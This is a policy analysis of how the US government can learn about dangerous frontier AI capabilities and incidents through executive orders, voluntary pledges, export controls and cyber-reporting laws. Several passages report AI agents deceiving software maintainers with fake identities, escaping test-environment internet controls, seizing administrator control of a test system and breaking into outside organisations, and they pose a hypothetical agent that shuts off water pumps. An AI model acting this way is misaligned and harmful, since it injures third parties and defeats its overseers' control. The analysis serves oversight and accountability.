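Occasionally, though, outside testers discover dangerous behaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that in its cyber tests in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. According to Nolan, these included creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and deceiving real software maintainers. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key cyber-safety filters. A government learned something valuable about the models' behaviour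 from the test, but the people they deceived suffered some harm.

CAISI's place in the new system is unclear. The order requires the three lead agencies to consult Commerce through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body, but it never names CAISI. A Commerce spokesperson declined to answer Axios' questions about this. A company that has already agreed to let CAISI test its models could therefore face a second review by different officials, unless the agencies combine the two reviews.

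### The Accord and its deadlines

Trump gathered technology executives at the White House on September 29, and six companies signed the Accord: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Later accounts list xAI under its parent company, SpaceX. Microsoft didn't sign, although it has an agreement with CAISI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the text fits on one page and sets out "four layers of controls and auditing", including checks by outsiders and by each company's independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start".

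The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House posted a list of them on X after meeting with the six companies. The table is based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
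| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

None of these steps involves telling the government about a particular flaw, incident or attack. The companies have to hire auditors by the end of December, but there is no deadline for finishing the audits or giving the findings to officials. The board committee commitment is weaker still, because a company that aimed to hold the meeting but didn't would still have met it.

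Clayton cited the Accord when he praised Anthropic and OpenAI for disclosing their encryption findings. He may have meant its general spirit, or he and the companies may share an understanding that goes beyond the published commitments. If they do, Congress would have to ask them what it is.

The Accord could still help indirectly, because a promise to monitor for incidents has some value even without a promise to report them. An internal monitoring team might have noticed the first of Anthropic's break-ins in April, months before the company went looking for them.

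### The task force

The Super Intelligence Force (the task force), which Trump announced on October 4, is closer than the Accord to being a channel for reports. Clayton chairs it, with three vice chairs: Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary; Scott Kupor; and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump chose in 2025 to chair the Federal Trade Commission. On October 15 it adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

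That week its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. They put Michael in charge of building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). This is the administration's most direct attempt to learn about developer incidents and misuse.

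The warning would be more convincing if companies knew what counted as a delay, but the Accord's published deadlines don't include one for notifications. Participants in the October 15 meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites. The task force instead asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including cybersecurity and "model control and accountability".

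Michael's role may also make some companies wary because he comes from the Pentagon. Anthropic, for example, might hesitate to volunteer an embarrassing failure to the department that declared it a supply-chain risk.

Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wanted the task force to do much more about defence. In their November letter they urged it to bring together AI developers, security companies, infrastructure operators, national laboratories and agencies including NIST and CISA. They wanted AI tools that could find flaws, write and test fixes, and protect exposed systems until they were permanently fixed. They also wanted NIST to lead in developing security standards for the AI agents doing this work, covering test environments, limits on access, continuous monitoring and audits.

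To get this started, they proposed a national "grand challenge" to cut the time between discovering a critical flaw and protecting people from it. They asked for a plan that gave each agency a job, set measurable milestones, and specified "the resources and authorities" needed.

Their standards might well have prevented Anthropic's incidents, which began when a test environment had an unintended internet connection. But the senators didn't ask for a duty to report such incidents. Their letter was mostly about what happens after someone finds a flaw, and a plan like theirs would work only if the people who could fix the flaws learned of them. The letter left the task force to work out whether it needed new legal powers to make that happen.

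### Who could enforce a breach

No one could enforce the Accord directly, because it is a set of promises with no stated penalty, and "morally binding" is not a legal category. In remarks quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had described the wider problem that no federal agency has "clear authority to step in when something goes wrong".

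The Federal Trade Commission could enforce some promises indirectly, because it can sue companies that deceive consumers. It has often done so when a company broke its own public promises about privacy or data security. If a developer told customers that an independent auditor had checked its models, and no auditor had, the commission would have a plausible case. A promise as vague as "minimum internal standards" would be much harder to enforce. The commission couldn't sue a company for failing to report an incident to the government if the company had never promised to.

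Investors might have more leverage. Basu notes that a prospectus for Anthropic's planned share offering leaked just before the signing. A company that sells shares to the public can face lawsuits and penalties from regulators if it misleads investors, so its statements about auditors and incidents would carry more legal risk than a pledge at the White House.

Criminal law could also give developers a reason to keep their Accord commitments. On December 3 the Justice Department issued guidance for prosecutors to use in judging compliance programmes at AI companies, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). Officials highlighted controls on agents, real-time monitoring and independent testing, which overlap a good deal with the Accord. Prosecutors generally consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to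 charge it and what penalty to seek, so a developer that ignored its commitments could look worse if it were already under investigation.

The June order tells the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, and it specifically mentions AI agents. But there has to be a crime first, and the main anti-hacking law generally requires intent. A company whose agent broke into a stranger's server by accident would argue that it had none. Failing to disclose a capability result isn't a crime under that law.

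The government's obligations are just as hard to enforce. The order expressly creates no rights enforceable against the United States in court. If an official leaked a company's unreleased model, the company couldn't sue under the order. It would need a separate agreement with enforceable confidentiality terms, which a cautious company might insist on before sharing anything.

The Accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the agreement legal force. The threat of regulation may be the companies' strongest incentive to comply, but it will weaken if they come to believe that no regulation will follow.

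### What each arrangement covers

The order and the Accord do best on capability results, and both have large gaps elsewhere.

| Finding | June order | Accord and task force |
|---|---|---|
| Capability result | Officials can test a covered model, if its developer offers it | An auditor might see the result; no published commitment to pass it on |
| Third-party flaw | The clearinghouse can receive it | No specific commitment |
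| Developer incident | No reporting channel | Michael's planned warning system |
| Misuse report | Tells prosecutors to pursue AI-enabled hackers, but creates no channel for tips from developers | Michael's planned warning system |

None of these arrangements suits the encryption weaknesses well. The order set up the clearinghouse for software flaws that a patch can fix. A developer could have offered the NSA its unreleased model under the framework, and the NSA's testers might eventually have found the same weaknesses. But the NSA would have learned of them much sooner if the company had told it, as Anthropic and OpenAI say they did.

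The Hugging Face case is more troubling for the voluntary approach. The most useful warning would have come on July 5, when OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken control of part of its test system. A company could have complied fully with both documents without telling the government anything that day.

### Is agreement good enough?

Voluntary arrangements have the advantage of speed. Officials put together a framework in two months, while Representative Burlison worried that a formal rule could take two or three years, though the framework was not very clear. Companies can also share information that would be hard to define in a statute. It is hard to imagine a reporting law that would have required developers to send the NSA their educated guess that they could crack encryption with enough computing power, yet that guess was probably one of the most useful things the agency heard all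 year.

An engineer may talk more freely to an official who can't fine the company, and a company facing penalties may let its lawyers write the shortest report the law allows. There is some evidence that disclosure can spread without compulsion. Anthropic disclosed its incidents soon after OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face breach, and Meta followed in early August. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a test run by Irregular, which had also run Anthropic's tests.

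However, this run of disclosures began only after a victim had gone public. Basu noted that on the day the companies signed the Accord, *The New York Times* reported that leaders at OpenAI had disregarded internal safety concerns months before its agents started breaking into other organisations. If that is right, a system that relies on trust would have failed, because the people deciding whether to tell the government were the ones who had dismissed the problem.

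Secrecy makes the arrangement harder for outsiders to trust. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that the framework "doesn't work" if only the companies know what is in it. In September the group joined other advocates in asking Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Officials could publish whom to contact, how long a review takes and which protections apply without helping anyone evade the tests. Small developers would benefit most, because they were not invited to the briefing. There is a decent argument for keeping the test questions and the threshold secret, since a developer could train its model to score just below a published line.

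Other critics think the arrangement isn't really voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advised them to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. That advice is sensible, and it shows how an optional review can become a routine part of releasing a model.

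This pressure probably makes companies disclose more than they otherwise would. But it affects them unequally, since a company that wants federal contracts has much more to lose than one that doesn't. It is also difficult for Congress to oversee. A committee can read a rule and question the officials who apply it, but a phone call may leave no record. Trahan, who wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, said the work should happen where it "can be seen and questioned".

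### The record of the 2023 commitments

AI companies had made a similar pledge before the Accord. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies joined later. One commitment was to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. To do this, companies would set up or join a forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum five days later. A company could therefore largely keep this promise through such a forum, without telling an agency about a specific finding.

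In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored the 16 companies on the eight commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They wrote a detailed scoring guide and gave credit only for behaviour that companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was slightly above half. Companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model), with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

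A zero doesn't prove that a company had poor security, since it may have good reasons not to publish how it protects its most valuable files. Any score for information sharing has the same problem. A developer would get no credit for privately warning the NSA every week, but it might get credit for a blog post about its commitment to openness. The study is therefore better evidence about accountability than about conduct. Two years after the companies made their promises, outsiders often couldn't tell whether the companies had kept them.

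Wang and her colleagues recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form others can verify. The Accord's external auditors could do some of that checking, if the companies let them see incident logs and records of what the government was told, and let them publish what they find.

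## The Defense Production Act, export controls and contracts: existing powers over developers

External auditors can examine only what a company agrees to show them, but some existing laws give the government more leverage, and officials could use them without waiting for Congress. In January 2024 the Commerce Department used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers answer a survey about their most powerful models. In June 2026 it used export controls to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models. Officials can also attach conditions to federal contracts, and in May 2026 an advocacy group urged them to make contracts depend on a security review.

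### What section 705 lets the President demand

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to organise industry for the Korean War. Presidents have since used it for purposes ranging from missile production to deliveries of baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. Its best-known powers let the government get goods it needs ahead of other customers, or pay companies to produce more of them, while Section 705 concerns information.

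The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* allows the President to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", when necessary or appropriate to administer the Defense Production Act. This includes requiring reports, making a company keep records, inspecting its premises and taking sworn testimony. In 2003 Congress added that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

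Before using the power, officials must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and confirm that no responsible agency already has adequate data. If a company defies a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court directly for an order. Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply also risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. A frontier developer's executives would probably take the prison term seriously, though the fine is trivial for a company that size.

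A company can have its answers treated as confidential by asking. Officials then can't disclose them unless the President decides that withholding them would harm the national defence, and an official who leaks them faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer. A developer probably gets firmer protection this way than when it volunteers information in a phone call. The confidentiality rule could also keep the information from Congress, because the section has no express exception for committees. It once had one, for the records of a 1950s price-control office, but Congress removed that paragraph in 1992.

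### Biden's reporting order

President Biden used this power in a new way on October 30, 2023. His executive order told the Commerce Department to require continuing reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to national security or public safety.

The companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the training process from attackers, who held each model's weights, and how they guarded those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, this included the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, finding software vulnerabilities and writing exploits, influencing real or virtual events, and whether a model could copy itself.

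Commerce was supposed to define which models counted. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report any that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second and met certain other conditions. At that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to train a model up to the 10²⁶ threshold, though in practice it would take longer because clusters don't run at their theoretical maximum.

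A computing threshold is crude, because a model's abilities also depend on its data and on how the developer refines it after the main training run. But a developer can estimate the number of operations before anyone knows what the model can do, so this kind of threshold can give officials earlier notice than the June 2026 order's, which depends on tests of a finished model.

### From a survey to a proposed rule

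On January 26, 2024, Commerce sent a single mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models, according to the Federal Register (2024). That September, it proposed a rule to make reporting routine.

Each quarter, a company would have told the department's Bureau of Industry and Security what it had done and what it planned to do over the next six months. The bureau would then have sent follow-up questions, according to the law firm Akin Gump's note *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. A company that no longer met the conditions would have had to keep reporting until it had filed seven quarterly reports with nothing new.

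The proposal covered training plans, weights and red-team results, and added a fourth category for "other information" about safety, reliability or national security risks. Commerce attributed this category to Biden's order, but the order's list has only the first three. The addition could have been important because it might have covered an agent's escape from a test environment or a customer's use of a model to attack someone, neither of which fits easily anywhere else.

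President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. Commerce hadn't finalised the rule by then. CIO Dive reported that Trump called the duty to submit safety tests overly burdensome and harmful to innovation.

The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports and removed the basis for the proposed rule, but it left section 705 in place. Commerce had received its survey power through an older order, Executive Order 13603, which the Congressional Research Service still treated as current in August 2026. So Commerce could apparently survey developers again without a new presidential order, although it would be unlikely to do so against the White House's wishes. The June 2026 order's bar on licensing wouldn't prevent this, because a survey isn't a licence.

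### Is the Act still in force?

The Act was in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire on December 11. Congress has to keep renewing most of it, and has done so at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A clause in a stopgap spending bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11. The bill became law on September 2, according to Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026).

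Another lapse is a realistic possibility, since the Act lapsed in October and November 2025. The effect on section 705 isn't entirely clear. The section lets the President obtain information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", but the expiry clause ends section 705 along with most of the Act. A company would therefore have a reasonable argument for ignoring a demand sent after the expiry date. Its argument would be much weaker if it had ignored a demand sent earlier, because the next section of the Act preserves lawsuits and prosecutions over past offences.

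Officials could also fall back on a similar power to require information outside the Act, in Title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Armed Forces*). It has the same condition about existing data and the same maximum prison term, but it serves a narrower set of defence-industry programmes, so it would be harder to apply to AI safety reports.

A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill to renew the Act until 2031. The bill would raise the maximum fine to $100,000 for refusing to provide information. It would also stop the President from using the Act's information-gathering power to obtain sensitive personal details, which could limit reports of misuse, since investigators often want to know who was behind an account. The bill had no Senate companion in mid-August, and it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

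### Does a power to study industry cover routine reports?

No court appears to have decided whether section 705 can support regular reporting by AI developers. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from a Georgetown University research centre, judged that the Act's application to AI "can be substantial". Critics think Biden stretched it too far. Leaving aside constitutional objections to compulsory reporting, the dispute comes down to four claims that the government would probably have to defend:

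1. AI developers are part of the industrial base that supports national defence.
2. Their reports concern "national defense" as the Act defines it.
3. Safety results help officials judge what industry can supply.
4. A permanent reporting duty is a proper use of a power to gather information and carry out studies.

Commerce argued in 2024 that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and security software already used AI, and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. Its case is stronger now that the Pentagon has agreements to run AI companies' systems on classified networks. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* warned that a president could treat almost any industry as tangentially related to defence, and that companies might then see the Act as a risk when investing in new technology. The warning is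 reasonable, but it applies much more strongly to a small developer with no defence customers than to a company whose models run on classified networks.

The meaning of "national defense" is also disputed. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, described Biden's order as driven by broad social concerns such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses, although it relied on a Cold War defence law. That criticism is fair for parts of the order, but its reporting section covered biological weapons and software exploits. The Act's definition includes homeland security and, in its second sentence, "critical infrastructure protection and restoration", which easily covers a flaw in a town's water-pump software. Commerce quoted only the first sentence in its 2024 proposal, leaving out the words that best support a demand for cyber findings.

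It is harder to show that safety results are evidence of what industry can supply. The findings in *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 2025) focus on industry's ability to provide materials and services for national defence and to prepare for wars, disasters and terrorism. A sceptical judge might conclude that officials can ask how many models a company can build, but not how dangerous they are. Commerce argued that the military can't depend on a model that is unreliable or easy to hack. That is persuasive for tests of reliability and security, but less persuasive for tests of whether a model would help a terrorist make a weapon. Commerce argued that officials needed those weapon-related results to decide whether the defence industry needed investment to counter the danger.

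The last claim is that quarterly reports with no end date look more like regulation than a study, which normally ends. On the wording alone, Commerce has the better argument, because section 705 expressly allows the President to require reports by regulation and mentions studies as only one of their uses. Commerce also said it needed an "ongoing assessment" because the technology was changing so fast. But judges have become less receptive to this kind of argument. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has demanded clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance. A quarterly questionnaire for a few large companies may not be significant enough to trigger that rule, though a judge could see it as the start of something bigger. Since 2024 judges have also no longer had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

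Officials can use section 705 only if no agency has adequate data, so a developer that lets CAISI test its models might also object that the government already has the capability results it needs. That objection would be much less convincing against a request for information about developer incidents, which CAISI's tests usually can't reveal.

Under the Defense Production Act, a single survey of the largest developers would probably survive a court challenge, and a requirement for quarterly reports on cyber capabilities would have a decent chance. A requirement to report every incident within days would be the hardest to defend, because it looks least like an effort to learn what industry can supply.

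### The licence requirement for Anthropic's models

The Trump administration has used export controls on frontier developers, though it hasn't publicly used section 705. The most detailed congressional account of the export-control episode is an August 3 letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). Schiff and four other Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly) sent it to six senior officials, including the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director.

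On June 12 Commerce told Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce let a defined set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30.

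The licence requirement described in *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) has the same effect, because it works as a ban until the department grants a licence.

The senators called the power "infrequently used" but didn't name it. It probably came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which Commerce can tell a single company in writing that a particular export needs a licence. Export rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. That would explain why the directive covered Anthropic's own staff.

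The senators apparently knew of no published criteria for such a decision. Commerce had cited a national security concern without saying what it was. According to the senators, it later turned out to be a narrow jailbreak finding. They asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates an unacceptable risk, and whether they would treat developers with comparable models the same way.

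Congress seems to have learned very little about the decision. The senators pointed out that Congress delegates power over exports to the executive branch, which therefore has to keep Congress fully informed. More than seven weeks after the directive, they were still asking which laws the administration would rely on, which officials made these decisions and how a company could appeal. Warner signed the letter, though he may have heard more in secret as vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee. The senators wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, but no reply appears to be public.

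If Commerce did use the 2018 law, some of their colleagues could have done more than write a letter. That law requires the department to give information it obtains under export controls, including licence applications, to a committee with jurisdiction when the chair or the senior minority member asks. The senior Democrats on those committees could have asked in June, since the worldwide shutdown was public enough for them to know there was something to ask for.

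### How a licence can produce information

A company that needs a licence has a strong incentive to tell officials what they want to know. Suppose Commerce won't let a model back online until the developer explains how a jailbreak works, demonstrates a fix and lists the foreign customers who had access. The developer can refuse, but it will lose business every day the model stays offline. Commerce can also attach conditions to a licence. For example, it could require the company to report any similar jailbreak within 48 hours and penalise the company for failing to do so.

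Anthropic and Commerce negotiated in private for 18 days, so outsiders don't know what information Anthropic had to provide. The senators suspected that officials might be using the threat of controls to get more than information. They asked about the legal basis for any formal or informal demands to change a model under threat of a penalty, and how officials recorded those demands. They also noted that OpenAI had limited public access to GPT-5.6 on June 26 after discussions with the administration. They mentioned no directive in that case, so the discussions alone may have led OpenAI to limit access.

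This leverage could easily make developers less open. A narrow jailbreak led to a worldwide shutdown in June, so a company that discovers another jailbreak has a good reason to fix it quietly. A shutdown may also drive customers away. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy, and the senators feared that such users would turn to Chinese models. American developers would then see less of how people misuse AI.

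### Making contracts depend on a review

Federal contracts give officials a less drastic way to apply pressure. On May 11, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the administration to screen frontier models before public release for their ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons development. Companies would have to pass the review to be eligible for government contracts (Godoy, 2026, *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*). CAISI would lead work on the requirements, and Congress would create a permanent office in the Commerce Department to enforce them.

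The proposal would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI products and services. Spending and revenue are easier to check than how dangerous a model is. But a small company with a cheap but dangerous model would fall outside the rules, as it might have under Biden's computing threshold.

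The review would give CAISI capability results that it now gets only by agreement. It wouldn't necessarily show what had gone wrong inside the company, but a contract could require the company to report that too. Defence contractors already have to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours, under a standard Pentagon clause that mainly protects systems holding sensitive defence information. Officials could write a similar clause requiring AI developers to report any model that reached an outside system without permission. If a company falsely certified that it had complied, the government might also be able to sue under the False Claims Act, which can make contractors that cheat the government pay three times its losses.

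A company can still refuse contract terms, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon in early 2026. Their dispute, which wasn't about disclosure, shows how a contract condition can backfire, because it gave agencies a formal reason to avoid Mythos.

### How the powers fare against the four kinds of finding

Officials can use all three powers to obtain capability results. The powers are less reliable for obtaining the other findings, mostly because officials would have to write the right question or condition in advance.

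| Finding | Defense Production Act | Export licence | Contract condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability result | Good fit; Biden's order required red-team results | Officials can ask for test results before granting a licence | The proposed review would test for it |
| Third-party flaw | A survey could ask for a list, but quarterly reports would be slow | Possible as a condition, though often unrelated to the export | Possible, and most natural for software the government uses |
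| Developer incident | Possible under the 2024 proposal's broad category; legally weaker | Possible as a condition, but hard to justify for a model that stays inside the company | A clause could require notice within days |
| Misuse report | Possible under the same category; the House bill could limit personal details | Most relevant when foreign customers are involved | Possible, but customers may object |

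The 2024 rule would probably have given the government some warning before the Hugging Face break-in, but not in time to prevent it. OpenAI's agents got around its internet controls in May, so a second-quarter report, filed after June 30, might have mentioned this. The agents took over part of the test system on July 5, in the third quarter, so a routine report on that wouldn't have been due until after September, more than two months after the break-in. The bureau could have asked follow-up questions sooner, but only if something in an earlier report had worried it.

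Export controls would have been even less useful, because OpenAI never planned to release the stronger of the two models. Woodward and Rogoyski make the related argument that regulators focus too much on the terms of public release and too little on how people deploy a model. A contract clause might have been more useful if it had defined an incident broadly enough to include agents taking over the developer's own test system.

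Biden's categories also left out the encryption weaknesses. He asked for test results on software vulnerabilities, and these were mathematical shortcuts. Commerce could have used section 705 to ask developers directly for any cryptographic weaknesses their models had found. But in the summer of 2026, most of the people who would have known to ask were at the NSA, and the companies were already telling them about the weaknesses.

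Even the reports Biden required could have left out the most urgent details. A developer might truthfully report that its model had found 20 zero-days in testing without naming the affected products. Officials would learn that the model was dangerous, but a utility using one of those products still wouldn't know it needed protection.

These powers mostly don't apply to foreign developers. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model on July 16 and planned to publish the weights later that month. Within a week of the release, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute had jointly assessed the model's cyber abilities. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. But the institutes couldn't learn from the tests which flaws Moonshot had already found with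 the model, or whether the model had ever escaped from a test.

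## CIRCIA and the 2015 sharing act: what Homeland Security can require or protect

Commerce's powers over developers come from laws about war production and exports, but the Department of Homeland Security has two laws that Congress wrote specifically for cyber security. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) directs CISA to make infrastructure organisations report serious incidents. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that volunteer threat data. As of December 8, 2026, the reporting duty hadn't taken effect, and the protections were due to expire three days later.

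### Who has to report under CIRCIA

CIRCIA leaves much of the detail to CISA. A covered entity is an organisation in one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy, water or information technology, that also meets a definition in CISA's final rule. A covered incident is a "substantial" cyber incident at a covered entity. The statute sets a minimum for "substantial", which is that the incident must cause a serious loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, endanger physical operations, disrupt business, or involve access through a compromised supplier such as a cloud provider.

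The organisation must report the incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and any ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The report describes the affected systems, the flaws the attacker used and whatever the organisation knows about the attacker.

CISA must make these reports available to other relevant agencies within 24 hours, so a utility's report could reach the NSA. Once the rule takes effect, CISA must also brief congressional leaders and the two homeland security committees every month. These briefings would give Congress a regular account of incidents, which it doesn't get from the June order or the White House Accord.

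### Requests, subpoenas and limits on use

If CISA suspects, perhaps from a news story, that a covered organisation has failed to report an incident, it can ask the organisation for information. If it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, CISA's director can issue a subpoena, and the attorney general can ask a federal court to enforce it.

This could be much faster than a congressional subpoena, but it is much narrower. CISA can use it only to learn about an incident that the organisation itself experienced, not what a developer knows about somebody else's software. State and local governments are exempt, including towns that run their own water systems.

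Organisations that report incidents get some protection. Their reports are exempt from public-records laws, and regulators generally can't punish a company using information they obtained only through its report. Nobody can sue a company for submitting a report, though victims can still sue over the incident itself. These protections also cover voluntary reports. If CISA has to subpoena the information, however, it can pass what it learns to prosecutors and regulators, which gives companies a good reason to report on time.

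### Four years without a rule

More than four years after CIRCIA became law, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 but missed an October 2025 deadline for the final version. It canceled a series of public meetings in spring 2026 because Homeland Security's funding had lapsed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reports that CISA held the meetings in June and hoped to finish the rule in September.

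CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1, and Mascellino found it still pending on November 10. The text isn't public. Many organisations had asked CISA to cover fewer companies and to fit the rule to existing reporting duties. The second request is reasonable. AMPYX CYBER's *CIRCIA Harmonization* points out that a utility may have to report the same incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions.

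A large frontier developer would probably be a covered entity if the final rule resembles the 2024 proposal. The proposal covered almost any organisation in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that was too big to count as a small business, along with some smaller ones, including companies that supply information technology to the federal government. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* estimates the total at 316,244 organisations. Companies that sell AI models clearly fit within the information technology sector, although AI isn't a sector of its own.

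If CISA narrows the rule, CIRCIA also gives it a good argument for still covering developers. In deciding whom to cover, the agency must consider whether a break-in at a company could expose sensitive information about vulnerabilities, or tools for testing defences, that would help someone disrupt infrastructure. In April 2026 Anthropic had details of thousands of unpatched vulnerabilities and a model that could find more.

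### A flaw in the pump software

Being covered by the rule matters less than it sounds. Suppose the rule is in force and a developer's unreleased model, during testing, finds the overlong-password flaw in the software that controls a town's water pumps. Hundreds of utilities use the software, and nobody has exploited the flaw.

CIRCIA doesn't require the developer to report the flaw, because the developer hasn't experienced a cyber incident. Congress left out events that put a system in imminent danger without compromising it, and a flaw that nobody has used is even further from being an incident. The software's maker and the utilities don't have to report it either. CISA can't subpoena the developer, since there is no unreported incident to ask about.

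The developer could still tell CISA voluntarily, and CISA could then search the open internet for vulnerable pump controllers. If it found some but could not tell who owned them, it could use a separate power, which Congress gave it in 2021, to subpoena the internet provider for the customer's identity so that it can warn the owner.

In a variation on this case, the developer's own agent gets online during a test through a connection that should have been closed, uses the flaw to log in to a utility's control system, and switches off two pumps.

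The utility would probably have to report this. The 2024 proposal covered water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, and switching off pumps affects physical operations. If the agent had only logged in and looked around, the utility could reasonably decide that the incident wasn't substantial. CIRCIA exempts good-faith security testing only when the system's owner asked for it.

CIRCIA puts the duty to report on the organisation that experienced the incident, even though the developer knows far more about the break-in than the utility does. It also doesn't require the developer to tell the utility. If the utility doesn't notice the break-in, it never forms a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, so the 72 hours for reporting never start. This is a realistic problem, because two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed.

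A utility that does notice an intrusion may not be able to report its source. Hugging Face reported its break-in without knowing whose model was responsible. CISA's voluntary reporting form, updated in November, now includes a question about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider, but none of those categories would identify the intruder as an AI company's test agent.

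The developer might have its own incident to report if the agent also compromised the developer's systems. On July 5, OpenAI's agents took administrator control of part of the company's test system, which looks like a loss of integrity. But a cyber incident has to happen "without lawful authority", and a company could argue that it had authorised its agents to work on that system. CISA could settle this by stating in the rule that an agent exceeding its permissions counts.

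CIRCIA fits better when outsiders break into a developer. If thieves stole a developer's model weights or its list of unpatched flaws, the developer would almost certainly have to report the theft. The closest case in 2026 was probably the unauthorised use of Mythos in April, because the users reportedly got in through an outside vendor's systems.

### What the 2015 sharing act protects

The 2015 sharing act is more useful than CIRCIA for a flaw that nobody has exploited. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the act encourages companies to share information that might prevent an incident, while CIRCIA collects reports on incidents that have already happened.

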